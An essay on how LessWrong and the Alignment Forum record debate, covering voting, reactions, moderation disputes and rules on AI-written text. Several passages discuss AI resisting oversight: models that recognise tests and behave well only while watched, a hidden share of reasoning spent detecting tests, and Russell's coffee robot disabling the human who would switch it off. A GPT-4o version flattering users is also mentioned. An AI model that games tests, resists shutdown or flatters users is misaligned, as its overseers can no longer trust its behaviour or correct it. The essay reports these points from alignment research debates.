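# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum tried to record argument: comment debates, dialogues, curated posts and annual reviews

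## Why a forum would try to record argument

LessWrong is a public internet forum where people publish essays and argue about them in the comments. It began as a site about human reasoning, but its largest topic is now artificial intelligence and how it may affect humanity's future. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the site in 2009 and seeded it with a long series of daily essays on how to think, which readers call the Sequences. He had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the site's mix of topics comes from the readers who were attracted by his interests in reasoning and AI.

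In a grant application, Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, recalls that MIRI stopped maintaining the first version of the site around 2012 and that by 2016 it was "basically dead", with about a quarter of its peak activity. Habryka rewrote the forum software from scratch, relaunched the site in late 2017 and recruited a team to run it. The team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to a wiki entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site that runs on the same software. Lightcone is a non-profit that depends largely on donations. It also runs a conference campus in Berkeley and has run a platform for donors, Lightcone Commons, since 2026. On that platform, it describes its work over the past decade as an attempt to let people share ideas despite strong disagreement. Below, "the site team" means Lightcone's staff.

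The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a narrower site for research on alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in line with human values. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry gives its launch date as 29 October 2018 and names a predecessor, the Agent Foundations Forum, from about 2015. The two sites share code, a database and user accounts, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. But only vetted members can post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) puts their number at 50 to 100. Members can also promote other people's work from LessWrong, which helps to explain how several hundred researchers had contributed some 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by 2021.

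By Lightcone Infrastructure's count, users added about 30,000 posts and 100,000 comments to LessWrong between 2017 and 2024. The posts total roughly 50 million words, and so do the comments, which average about 500 words each. Someone who reads only the posts therefore misses about half of what people wrote on the site in those years.

### Posts, comments and karma

A post is an essay with a page of its own. Readers comment below it, other readers reply to the comments, and the discussion branches. Readers also vote on posts and comments. These votes add up to the karma of each post or comment, and the karma of everything a user has written adds up to that user's score. The site team asks readers to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, so a vote doesn't show whether they think it is true. Since 2022, readers have also been able to vote separately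 on whether they agree with a comment.

Votes do not weigh the same. A click casts a normal vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. The strength of both depends on the voter's karma, on a scale set out by jimrandomh, one of the site's developers:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
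| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If ten newcomers each give a comment a normal upvote, it gains ten points, and one user with 25,000 karma can remove them all with a single strong downvote. The weight of a strong vote grows much more slowly than karma does. It slightly more than doubles when a user's karma rises a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000.

The site team weights votes so that people who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new sign-ups. This is a sensible defence against crowds who turn up for one popular post, but it is somewhat circular, since users earn trust by pleasing voters who already have it. The scores also affect what readers see, because the front page ranks recent posts by both age and karma, so a post with more upvotes stays near the top for longer.

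Authors also have some control over the record. A user with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments from their own front-page posts, or remove a whole thread without leaving a notice in its place, although the site keeps a public moderation log.

### Learning the field in 2017 and in 2020

The team wanted these features partly because alignment research had been hard to learn from the outside. In a 2024 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that in 2017 a newcomer basically could not understand the field and contribute to it from public written material, or could do so only after 200 hours or more. The field depended on personal conversations with a few core researchers, mostly around MIRI and around Paul Christiano, who later headed the Alignment Research Center. Anyone who didn't know these researchers couldn't ask them questions, and had to work from whatever they had found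 time to write up.

When the AI Alignment Forum launched in 2018, its developers listed several existing places to publish, including OpenAI's blog and the blog of DeepMind's safety researchers. They complained that none of these sites could host a discussion among the 50 to 100 people then working in the field, and that where discussion did happen, nobody could be sure what the other participants already knew. They wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. They chose a forum because they expected criticism there to come faster and cover more.

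They had also asked the people they invited to the trial version how much of each kind of post they wanted, on a scale where 5 meant a third of all posts and 4 meant one every week or two. The 34 who answered gave new theoretical research an average of 4.4, informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions 4.1, and attempts to explain or summarise earlier work 3.7. This was a small group of insiders, but they wanted to see the arguing nearly as much as the results. By 2021 the site team also hoped that, in the longer term, the forum would be the "archive and library of the field".

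Lightcone Infrastructure claimed in the 2024 post that by 2020 many people had a workable way into the field through 20 to 30 hours with the best material on LessWrong. As support, it quoted Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, who wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Lightcone repeated the passage in its December 2025 appeal and "largely" stood by it.

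Both the estimate and the quotation appear in fundraising appeals, and the 2024 appeal sought about $3 million. Lightcone doesn't explain how it estimated the hours, and nobody seems to have timed any newcomers in either year. Shah knew the material well but had also contributed to it, having written and compiled *Value Learning*, one of the introductory series with which the forum launched. Shah's rating is also less flattering than it looks in a fundraising post, because the thirtyfold improvement only reaches 3 out of 10.

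A forum can hold good texts without giving newcomers a good way through them, as a comment under the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ suggests. The reader had come to the field late that year and taken the FAQ's reading list literally, starting with the series at the top, *Embedded Agency*, by two MIRI researchers. The reader found it a confusing introduction, though came to appreciate it later, and could not get a clear idea from the page of what else there was to read. The reader noted that this was one person's experience. Another commenter later called the list even more outdated, and the site team agreed, saying it had not got around to revising it.

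The better evidence for the team's case comes from particular posts. In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, published a long FAQ on Christiano's research agenda. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, said that reading it was the first time the agenda made sense as a whole, and that it was a major factor in the decision to work on the agenda. Lightcone also argues, seemingly correctly, that Zhu might have spent the same time understanding Christiano's views without any forum. But then Yudkowsky could not have read the write-up, and nobody else would have seen Zhu's understanding or Yudkowsky's response to it.

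The forum may also have helped by loosening people's standards for what was fit to publish. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said in 2021 that LessWrong had made it easier to polish and post dialogue-style writing that had previously been private.

### What a summary loses

Most of the posts that Lightcone holds up as successes are explanations, such as Zhu's FAQ, an overview of eleven proposals for building safe AI, and a cartoon introduction to MIRI's theoretical work. A newcomer can learn from an explanation what Christiano thinks, but it is less useful for learning why Yudkowsky, after hearing all of it, still disagrees. This matters more in alignment than it would in a settled science, because newcomers have to learn the disputes as well as the positions. The site team calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on the basic framework, and notes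 that they do not agree on how hard the problem is either.

In an invented conversation, Ana and Ben disagree about whether a company can find out that an AI model will misbehave before releasing it. Ana thinks testing will show it. Ben first replies that thorough tests cost too much, but when Ana names a price, he admits that a company could afford it. He then objects that a model able to recognise a test could behave well for as long as the test lasts. Ana suggests building the tests from recorded customer requests, so that there is nothing to recognise. Ben says this would work for everyday requests but not for rare and dangerous situations, such as a model getting hold of the passwords to its maker's servers. Somebody would have to stage those, he says, because no recordings of them exist, and Ana concedes this.

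By now Ana and Ben have traced their disagreement to whether a model can tell a staged emergency from a real one. Ana would give up on testing for such cases if she were convinced that it could, and Ben would agree to it if he were convinced that it couldn't. LessWrong users call a point like this a crux, meaning that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion.

The next day a colleague asks how it went, and Ana says that she thinks testing before release works and that Ben has doubts. That is true, but when the colleague meets Ben, she may well start with the cost of testing, an objection Ana answered in two minutes. She doesn't know that Ben now accepts tests built from recorded requests, that Ana has conceded something about the rare cases, or that an experiment might settle their remaining disagreement. A more careful summary would probably mention the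 crux but still omit the cost, because a failed objection seems unnecessary to people who heard it answered, even though the answer would be useful to the next person who thinks of it.

A full transcript of Ana and Ben would run to many pages, with false starts and digressions, and few people would finish it. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's FAQ, asked for a feed without dialogues (posts that a few people write in turns), on the grounds that a single author with one thought to convey is briefer and more coherent. So the features that the site team built had to balance keeping enough of the argument for a stranger to follow against keeping the record short or orderly enough that a stranger would want to read it.

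### Five questions about a recorded argument

The sites have tried several ways to record argument, including comment threads, conversations that MIRI published from 2021, dialogues, curated posts and an annual review of older posts. Five questions apply to all of them.

1. Are the steps of the argument written down? A reader who disagrees with Ana should be able to find the particular step to reject, and a bare conclusion gives them nothing to get hold of.
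2. Can a reader see which objections somebody answered and which ones people dropped? Silence is hard to interpret here. An objection without a reply may have been decisive, or too weak to bother with, or the author may have been on holiday.
3. Does the text record changes of mind? Ben's concession about recorded requests tells a later reader more than Ben's final position does. An author who quietly corrects an essay improves it and erases this information at the same time.
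4. Can someone find the argument and follow it years later? That depends on links and search, and also on how much the participants assumed that everyone knew. It gets harder as the pile grows. In its December 2025 appeal Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the amount of new content had more than tripled, much of it in breach of the site's policy on AI-generated text.
5. Who wrote, who judged, and who was absent?

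The last question is about people, and a text can do well on the other four and badly on this one. Two participants may set out every step of their disagreement when a third researcher, whom nobody invited, would have said it rested on a mistake. Judging is also uneven, because one long-standing user's strong vote can outweigh the votes of ten newcomers, and the site team picks the curated posts itself. The team also supplies most of the figures on how its features have performed, and it raises money partly by citing them. Hardly any figures cover absent people, because a researcher who makes an objection over lunch and never posts it does not appear in a count of comments or votes.

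## Comment threads as a record of debate

Most debate on LessWrong takes place in comment threads. Each reply sits directly below the comment it answers, so if three people reply to an objection, the thread splits into three branches, and each continues until someone stops replying. If Ana and Ben had argued this way, Ben's worry about the cost of testing would still be on the page with the price Ana gave below it, and a newcomer with the same worry could find both.

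The site sorts comments largely by score rather than by date. Readers can choose another order or highlight comments posted since a given date. The site also shortens some comments when there are many. Paul Christiano's *AMA*, which invited LessWrong users to ask him anything over two days in 2021, has 144 comments, and readers have to click to see all of them in full.

Each comment has its own web address. This matters for the record because a later writer can link to a single objection without asking anyone to read the rest of the thread.

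### Agreement votes and reactions

Users had long complained that people upvoted comments they agreed with, regardless of what the site team said votes were for. By June 2022 the team had added a separate vote for agreement to all new comment threads, after trying it on at least 15. This vote doesn't affect the author's karma or the comment's ranking, and it applies only to comments, not to posts. The team hoped that readers would now upvote good comments even when most of them thought the comments were wrong.

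The agreement score is useful to someone reading an old thread. A comment with high karma and negative agreement is probably a well-made case for an unpopular view, which the single score would have hidden. But the agreement score is crude. One user saw a score of −10 that came from a single vote, since strong votes count for more on agreement as well as on karma. Another couldn't make sense of their own comment's scores, +8 on karma and −9 on agreement, and said that such numbers made them want to stop commenting. A comment also gets only one agreement score, however many claims it makes, so one user posted each claim as a separate reply to let people vote on them separately.

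Another objection was that a disagree button might satisfy the urge to disagree. Without one, an annoyed reader had to work out exactly what was wrong and write a comment, which put the reasons on the record. david_reinstein (2022), in *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?*, suggested copying the feature anyway, while noting that its reviews on LessWrong were mixed.

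Reactions are more specific than votes. They are small icons with fixed meanings and, unlike votes, they show who clicked them. The list in *LessWrong Reacts* includes "Strong Argument", "Weak Argument", "That's a crux" and "Not a crux". In 2023 the team also let readers attach a reaction to a passage of a comment, which then shows a dotted underline. If Ben had marked Ana's sentence about recorded requests as a crux, a stranger could see that it mattered to him, even if he wrote nothing more.

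Two of the early reactions were "Not planning to respond" and "I already addressed this". Some users found them rude, and they can be as a reply to a long paragraph, but they make silence easier to interpret. One user suggested that "I already addressed this" should show where the point was addressed, which would make it even more useful.

The meanings of the icons have also shifted. During the trial, *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting* (2023) warned that the team might rename reactions after people had used them, so "Roll to disbelieve" could become "Skeptical". The team later removed eleven little-used or redundant reactions, including "I'd bet this is false", which almost never led to a bet.

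It is hard to say whether these features improve the arguments, because the case for them rests mostly on users' impressions. When the team had reactions switched on by default for half of new posts, a user proposed assigning them at random and comparing how much people wrote, in case clicks were replacing replies. The team soon enabled reactions everywhere, reasoning that at the current rate of posting the sample would be too small for an interesting comparison. *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, which discusses the software behind both sites, is an essay rather than a quantitative study.

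### Two threads under one post

When a post appears on both sites, LessWrong shows every comment, but the Alignment Forum shows only those that its members made there or promoted from LessWrong. The Alignment Forum's threads are therefore shorter and more expert.

Comments can also be moved off the Alignment Forum and left only on LessWrong. Under the LessWrong copy of a 2019 debate about AI risk, commenters discussed how poor the level of debate had been. According to a bracketed note, one of their comments first appeared on the Alignment Forum and is now visible only on LessWrong. That seems a fair decision for a research site, as the exchange was more about the debaters than about the problem. But someone who reads only the Alignment Forum can't tell whether an objection is missing because no outsider raised it or because no member promoted it. A researcher who wants to know whether anyone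 has already made a point has to check LessWrong, which has the fuller record.

### Zhu's FAQ and the argument about corrigibility

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu (2018) tried to clear up common confusions about Christiano's plan for safe AI. The plan begins with an AI assistant weak enough for people to supervise. In a step Christiano calls amplification, many copies of the assistant work together on problems that one copy couldn't handle. In the next step, distillation, the team of copies helps train a single new assistant, stronger than any one of them but weaker than the whole team. The cycle then repeats. During training, the team questions the new assistant at random and very thoroughly about the reasons for its actions, and punishes it severely for anything subversive.

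A small fault in the first assistant might grow with each round. Christiano's answer is to aim for corrigibility, which in the FAQ means roughly that the assistant is extremely cautious about whether it is really helping and checks with its overseers when unsure. Zhu reports two intuitions behind this, that corrigibility has a simple core that people should find easy to instil, and that a somewhat corrigible assistant will want to become more so, so faults should shrink from round to round.

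Yudkowsky replied at length, but began by asking how far Christiano endorsed the FAQ, because he didn't want to put much effort into arguing with a view that Christiano might not hold. The post now contains a note that Christiano has no major disagreements with it, and another commenter quoted the note under Yudkowsky's question. According to the note, earlier drafts contained serious errors, which Christiano asked to have corrected. Zhu doesn't list the errors, which is a pity, because Zhu made them even after many conversations with Christiano, so other readers would probably make them too.

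Yudkowsky then guessed at where he and Christiano disagreed. He took Christiano to believe that present-day training methods, given far more computing power, could teach a system to imitate labelled examples of good behaviour without giving it motives of its own. Yudkowsky thought that a training process strong enough to reproduce human-like thinking might also give the system such motives. He also expected the trained system to have "weird squiggles", meaning it would break on unusual inputs that looked ordinary by the standards of its training.

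His other point was about corrigibility. He granted that it probably had a simpler core than human values as a whole, but doubted that training on examples would find it, because deferring to somebody else is unnatural for a mind. Natural selection shaped humans to spread their genes, but they did not end up deferring to it. He argued that people would also stop deferring to a very strange alien that ate babies once they had thought through what their own values implied, however much they had learned to respect it in childhood.

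Christiano answered these points separately. He said he didn't know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles, and that if a system makes mistakes on new kinds of input, its makers can retrain it on them. He agreed that this doesn't help when even one mistake is unacceptable, for example if the system wrongly decides it is time to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. On corrigibility, he distinguished how easily a system can learn it from whether many corrigible agents can form a stronger one without new, incorrigible goals appearing. He called the second question tricky, and said he would be very happy if it turned out to be their whole disagreement.

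Other people found gaps that neither man had pointed out. One commenter examined the argument that each round preserves safety. It relies on two guarantees about the team of copies, that it performs well on average and that it never works against correction itself. But the team also has to notice when the new assistant has picked up a bad goal. Neither guarantee ensures this, since a team that performs well on average might miss an obscure case, and a well-behaved team may still be bad at spotting bad goals in others. So the commenter proposed a third guarantee, that the team can detect violations in the assistants it trains.

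Another commenter could not see what would rule out an assistant that spends 99% of its thinking on being corrigible and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether it is being tested. Christiano had said that the overseer could probe the assistant's behaviour in hypothetical situations as well as inspect its actions. The commenter said they were still confused after that answer.

The thread therefore shows the steps of the argument, in places unusually clearly, but not its outcome. One commenter objected that the two guarantees were not enough for good performance and safety, and Christiano replied. Another participant then asked for the objection to be written up as its own post, and said they couldn't quite tell how far Christiano's reply had dealt with it. Christiano said that part of Yudkowsky's criticism responded to a misreading of his proposal, and thought it wasn't worth discussing until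 other things were clearer. The thread ends without either man stating what they had settled.

About thirty later posts and comments link to the FAQ, the last from November 2024, including two 2020 guides to Christiano's agenda. When a reader elsewhere on LessWrong asked why Yudkowsky thought corrigibility unnatural, someone replied with a link to his comment under the FAQ, and the relevant paragraphs soon appeared in the new thread. Years later another researcher compared Yudkowsky's and Christiano's writings on corrigibility in a document listed on the site as a 127-minute read. The researcher mostly agreed with Christiano, but thought that developers would have to train for corrigibility directly rather than expect it to emerge.

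Some of Yudkowsky's side of the case may never have been written down. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later attempt to explain MIRI's confidence that alignment is difficult, describes a sentence from a draft of the online material for MIRI's book on AI risk. That sentence gave MIRI's technical intuitions from its own research as the real reason for its particularly strong confidence. Readers can't acquire such intuitions from a comment thread, even when it preserves the arguments based on them.

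### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

The 2019 debate took place on Facebook, where Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, had shared a short opinion piece in which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told readers not to fear the Terminator. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, objected in the comments, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, joined in. Ben Pace copied the exchange to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "for posterity" as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Pace, a member of the site team, tidied the formatting, fixed some typos and offered to make changes for anyone quoted.

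Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. LeCun and Zador thought that the drive to survive or dominate came from human evolution and that machines would have no reason to share it. Russell replied with the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot can first press a button that disables the human.

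Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is better whenever *p* is greater than zero, and the robot needs no instinct for self-preservation to work this out. Russell said this point could not be addressed because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

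LeCun did not reply to this at once, so Bengio asked him what he thought of Russell's point. LeCun answered that the robot would stop caring about its survival once it had delivered the coffee, and that nobody competent would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He said its makers could add more safeguards if it behaved badly in ways they had not foreseen.

LeCun was proposing a penalty for pressing the button. If the penalty is *c*, the robot can expect 1 − *c* from pressing, and it will leave the human alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. Both men could be right, because Russell's result holds for the robot he described, and LeCun was saying that nobody would build that robot. They disagreed about whether engineers can foresee which penalties a much more capable machine will need, or can add them in time. Russell's argument also bears on this question, because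 a machine that expects its makers to change its objective has a reason to stop them.

A commenter under Pace's copy described the disagreement more clearly than the debaters had, as a divide between people who expect to fix problems by experiment as they arise and people who think this particular problem needs a theory beforehand. The commenter thought the divide was hard to cross because each side's confidence comes from what it has seen work elsewhere. This seems to be the crux, and it is in the record only because Pace had moved the debate to a place where others could discuss it.

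The debate ended without either side giving way. A user who later reviewed the post didn't think anyone had significantly changed their mind, and worried that the exchange would confuse newcomers. Another user, who mentioned it when discussing LeCun's later work, admitted not finishing it because it was long and hard to skim. The coffee robot example has lasted better than the rest of the debate. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a separate LessWrong post, responds to that disagreement. The French site Parlons Futur also reproduced the exchange, with a note explaining Russell's technical terms.

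Pace's copy also shows how much this kind of record depends on someone making the effort to save it. LeCun and Russell were not writing for LessWrong, and an argument in the comments under a Facebook post is hard to find after a month. Without a copy, alignment researchers would have had to rely on other people's accounts of what LeCun thought.

### Barnett and what MIRI had claimed

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on LessWrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 had shown a good deal of common sense about what people want, and some users thought MIRI should therefore be less pessimistic. MIRI usually answered that it had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making the AI care about them. The dispute was partly about how to read what MIRI staff had written years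 before.

Barnett accepted this and argued more narrowly that one part of the problem had proved easier than MIRI expected. That part was specifying, in a form a machine could use, which outcomes are good and which are bad. MIRI had treated this as a serious problem too, but by 2023 anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get back a judgement about as sensible as most people's.

Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had been talking about how to get human values into an AI's preferences, not into its picture of the world. The complexity of those values mattered because a complicated target is harder to instil than a simple one. In his view, GPT-4's good answers are evidence about what it knows, and MIRI had not predicted that an AI would lack that knowledge. Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, disputed Barnett's reading of the old texts too. Barnett answered that they were rebutting a claim the post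 had explicitly disowned. He said his argument was about having a usable specification of human values, not about what an AI understands.

They did not settle it. Both sides could point to old essays and talks, but these predated any need to distinguish an AI that understands human values from a specification that people can consult, and some passages fit either reading. An archive can show what someone wrote in 2007 or 2016, but it is less helpful for working out how they would have answered a question nobody had yet asked.

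A user called Linch summarised Barnett's argument in a comment on this thread, and Barnett linked to it from the top of the post as largely right. He also added a warning there that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values, so new readers see the most common misreading corrected before they reach the argument. Linch's summary covers only the post and does not set out the positions Barnett and Yudkowsky had reached by the end of the thread.

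### What branching gains and loses

The main advantage of a branching thread is that people can deal with each point where it comes up. Under Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky remarked that if training were as well behaved as Christiano hoped, generative adversarial networks (a method that trains two neural networks against each other) would have worked the first time anyone tried them. Someone replied that, by their inventor's account, they had worked the first time, on the night he thought of them. Christiano added that the point wasn't very important to his position, because he didn't mind a lot of tinkering provided it could go on alongside the rest of the work. This exchange might have taken up ten minutes of a spoken debate, but here it had its own branch, and the discussion of corrigibility carried on next to it. Some users later asked for LessWrong's dialogues to branch in the same way.

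A thread is also open to people nobody thought to invite, such as the commenter who noticed the missing third guarantee. In practice, though, it helps to comment early. One reader who commented on the FAQ five months after it appeared decided not to polish the comment because few people were likely to see it.

The disadvantage is that each reply answers the comment above it, and no one has the job of saying which branches mattered or what follows from all of them together. Christiano considered the exchange about adversarial networks a side issue, for example, but it looks just like the one about catastrophic mistakes, and a reader has to get some way into it to find that out. Scores help a little, but they measure what voters liked, and a comment that settles a dull technical point may not get many votes. When a branch stops, readers also can't tell whether the last person won the argument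 or the other one lost interest.

Someone can do this job by hand. Bengio did part of it on Facebook by asking LeCun for an answer, and Pace specifically thanked Bengio for facilitating. Authors can do it too, as Zhu and Barnett did when they later added notes to their posts. But it is extra work, and by then the people who understand the argument best have already spent hours on it.

One reader of the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano thought the format was the problem. As far as this reader could tell, most of the progress came from Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations of his plan, and there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones. The reader asked why the two hadn't spent a weekend together finding their cruxes. Another reader replied that this might well be more efficient, but that everyone else would then see only a "black-box". Both seem right, since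 a weekend would probably have taken Yudkowsky and Christiano further than the thread did, but the commenter who found the gap in the guarantees would not have been able to read the discussion.

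## Why some researchers stayed out of comment threads

A thread contains only the objections that people were willing to post. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and Christiano soon wrote a response. A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment research had also listed disagreements with Yudkowsky, but kept the list private for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the objections. The student later explained in a comment that the main reason was the work of turning notes into a proper post. The student also had no name in the field, worried that readers would take a rebuttal for a newcomer's ramblings, and thought someone better known would probably write one anyway, as Christiano did. Finally, the student was angry about Yudkowsky's list and feared that it would show.

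Some people post and then regret the conversation that follows. *Here's Why I'm Hesitant To Respond In More Depth* (2023) is a standing reply that its author could link to when put off by a comment. Such comments made the author anxious about trolls and contests over status. Some commenters dwell on a genuine but minor fault, miss what the post was for, or treat a deliberate omission as an oversight. Others ask for a lot of work with no sign that anybody will appreciate it, or reply too generally, as when someone answers a detailed analysis of one company's shares by saying that nobody can beat the market. Others find shallow faults with no interest in improving the post, or complain that it isn't as good as it could be.

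The author says repeatedly that these comments are not blameworthy, and that replying less probably means missing some good conversations. Some of the comments are also correct, and a reader deciding whether to trust a post may want to know about a minor fault even if the author is tired of hearing about it.

Later in 2023 a member of the site team asked users, "How do you feel about LessWrong these days?" One person slightly dreaded logging on, and also dreaded posting that answer in case they lost the moderators' goodwill. A writer who used to post strange ideas as soon as they had them now held them back, expecting a discouraging reception. A user who doubted that AI would kill everyone felt that people no longer thought sceptics worth arguing with. Someone else complained that comments on posts more than two weeks old often got no response, so careful comments felt wasted.

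The site's automatic limits on commenting had put off another user. Their last 20 comments were in quiet discussions where hardly anyone voted, and the software then restricted how often they could post. For a while afterwards they commented on popular posts instead, to collect upvotes. The limit was presumably meant for people who add little, but it also discouraged this user from commenting in discussions that few others read.

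Many answers were positive. A writer on fertility and embryo screening had found the discussions under their posts unusually good, and someone who worked on alignment and had spent years in academia much preferred LessWrong. People who had already left were unlikely to see the question, so the answers may understate how many people the site had put off. But requests for feedback also attract complaints, which may have skewed the answers the other way.

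Nobody in the thread said that an employer limited what they could post. Researchers at AI companies may well face such limits, and those who do may not be free to say so.

Some people had a better place to write. Under a note in *sunwillrise's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher and essayist Gwern explained why building up a personal website now took priority over writing for LessWrong. Gwern can design a page there to suit a particular essay and keep everything in one place, partly for the benefit of AI systems, and these advantages would remain even if people on LessWrong were more polite.

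### Said Achmiz and the cost of an answer

The site team's fullest account of why authors stay away is Oliver Habryka's *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), which announced a three-year ban on Achmiz, one of the site's most prolific critics. Habryka had spent about a hundred hours almost every year since the relaunch trying to change how Achmiz commented.

When Habryka asked people about LessWrong's culture, more than half gave one of two answers. Some said the site was valuable because it forced people to get their arguments in order. Others said it was unrewarding because commenters tore apart some side point and implied that the author was stupid. Achmiz's comments had often contributed to both impressions, and Habryka thinks both are right.

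Habryka's main argument is that critical comments take much longer to answer than to write. He guesses that an acceptable answer takes about five times as long, so if ten readers each spend six minutes on an objection, the author has five hours of work. Authors also can't leave a thread as freely as critics can, because an author who stops replying seems to have no answer.

Achmiz thought authors should feel that pressure. In comments that Habryka quotes, he wrote that an author always owes an answer to a simple request for a definition or an example, and that readers should assume an author who gives none is ignorant. He thought this would be very little work for anyone who had written a good post, because one clarification would end the matter. Habryka replies that this was never an accepted duty on the site, but that most authors have never seen a moderator say so.

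Votes can make this worse. According to Habryka, few people still vote by the third level of replies, and those who do tend to be moderators or a small group of very active users with strong votes. An author whose answers lose points may conclude that the whole site is against them. Habryka doesn't look at who voted for what, so this is partly a guess, and he says it would not have justified a ban by itself.

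The team had tried milder remedies. Moderators warned Achmiz several times and encouraged authors to use a tool that let them ban individual commenters from their own posts. Achmiz then argued that authors who used the tool deserved criticism for it. In 2023 the team limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka says Achmiz improved for a few months and then started again. By Habryka's estimates, four of the site's arguments about Achmiz and moderation total about 192,000 words.

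### The case for a difficult critic

The longest reply, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), is by a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts for the site. Its central argument is that a forum can force people to improve their arguments only if commenters point out the flaws, including errors on side points, which other readers may otherwise believe.

The author describes emailing Achmiz a new version of a post that had taken months to write, because readers had misunderstood its conclusion. Achmiz said it was still confusing and, after further explanation, pointed out flaws in an analogy the author was fond of. The author eventually cut the analogy, which made the passage duller but clearer. Many people would have noticed how much the author liked the analogy and not criticized it.

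The reply also makes a strong case about the details of the ban. Benjamin Hoffman, a LessWrong writer, had given an account of yeast as an example of a good explanation and said it would enable readers to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz linked to cider-making instructions which warned that naive methods give poor results. Habryka cited this as an insinuation against Hoffman, without discussing whether Achmiz was right about the cider. Whether he was right matters to the record, because a later reader might want to use Hoffman's account to make cider.

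But the complaints Habryka reports are not enough to support the reply's claim that users do not see misrepresentation by critics as a widespread problem. Soon after reporting them, Habryka describes comment sections derailed by somebody's overconfident assumption about what the author meant.

Habryka shares some of the worry about losing critics. He describes two ways a forum can go bad. In the "LinkedIn attractor", members protect each other's reputations and nobody says anything negative. In the "sneer attractor", people tear things down without saying exactly what is wrong with them. He credits Achmiz with helping to keep LessWrong out of the first, but thinks Achmiz pulled it towards the second. In the discussion of *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, one person argued that a site doesn't have to choose between the two, because people can criticise clearly and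 honestly without being cruel.

In reply, the friend proposes an alternative: let authors who dislike Achmiz ban him from their own posts, and leave him free to comment elsewhere. This compromise only works if authors can ban him without a public argument about whether they are cowards. In the month before the site-wide ban, a user did ban Achmiz from his posts, and Achmiz and others called him a coward for it.

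Hoffman had a mixed view of Achmiz. Habryka quotes him calling Achmiz annoying and rude and saying that his demands for rigour did not seem sensibly prioritised. Habryka also reports that Hoffman once gave up on a thread with Achmiz in frustration. But according to *Said Achmiz Helps Me Learn*, a reader's defence of Achmiz, Hoffman disputed the moderators' suggestion that a ban would attract a better audience.

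Habryka's argument about time holds even if every objection is correct, because authors have limited time. The friend is right that a ban also removes correct objections, and that this hurts later readers. Comparing the two losses would require knowing how many authors Achmiz drove away and how many errors only he would have caught. Habryka relies on years of conversations with users, and the friend on personal experience and a close reading of particular threads. On that evidence, the ban is defensible as a way to keep authors, but it is hard to see how it made the record more accurate.

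### Text that nobody wrote

Since 2025, moderators and readers have also had to ask whether a person wrote what they are reading. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, new content tripled that year, which drastically increased the work of enforcing the site's AI rules. Chatbots were recommending the site to hundreds or thousands of people a day and helping people write poor posts for it. Lightcone blames a jump in rejected posts in March 2025 on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was unusually inclined to flatter its users.

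To cope, the team rebuilt its moderation page to work like a fast email program and improved its automatic detection of AI text. The team says the new page cut processing time by about 40%. If that means 40% less time per submission, three times as many submissions would still take 1.8 times as long to process.

In March 2025 LessWrong adopted its first policy on text written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Established users could use a model as an assistant if they vouched for the result, added significant value, and spent at least a minute on every 50 words. They also had to avoid the typical chatbot style. The team later admitted that this last condition amounted to a ban, which it had enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on others.

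LessWrong announced its current rules on AI-written text in March 2026, along with a new text editor. Text counts as AI output if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a model substantially revised a person's draft. Authors must put such text in a labelled block that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. The rules allow code, light editing by a model, and facts or arguments that an author found with a model's help but put into their own words. Software rejects a post if too much of its unlabelled text looks machine-written, and this now applies to established users too.

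Newcomers face stricter rules. A note on the 2025 policy page bars first-time writers from using any AI text, while the 2026 announcement says only that a new user's post is "pretty unlikely" to get through if it is mostly labelled blocks. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts on its own, may post only with a human collaborator who puts in real effort and vouches for the result. The team makes an exception only for an agent that has information not widely known and good reason to think publishing it would substantially improve humanity's future.

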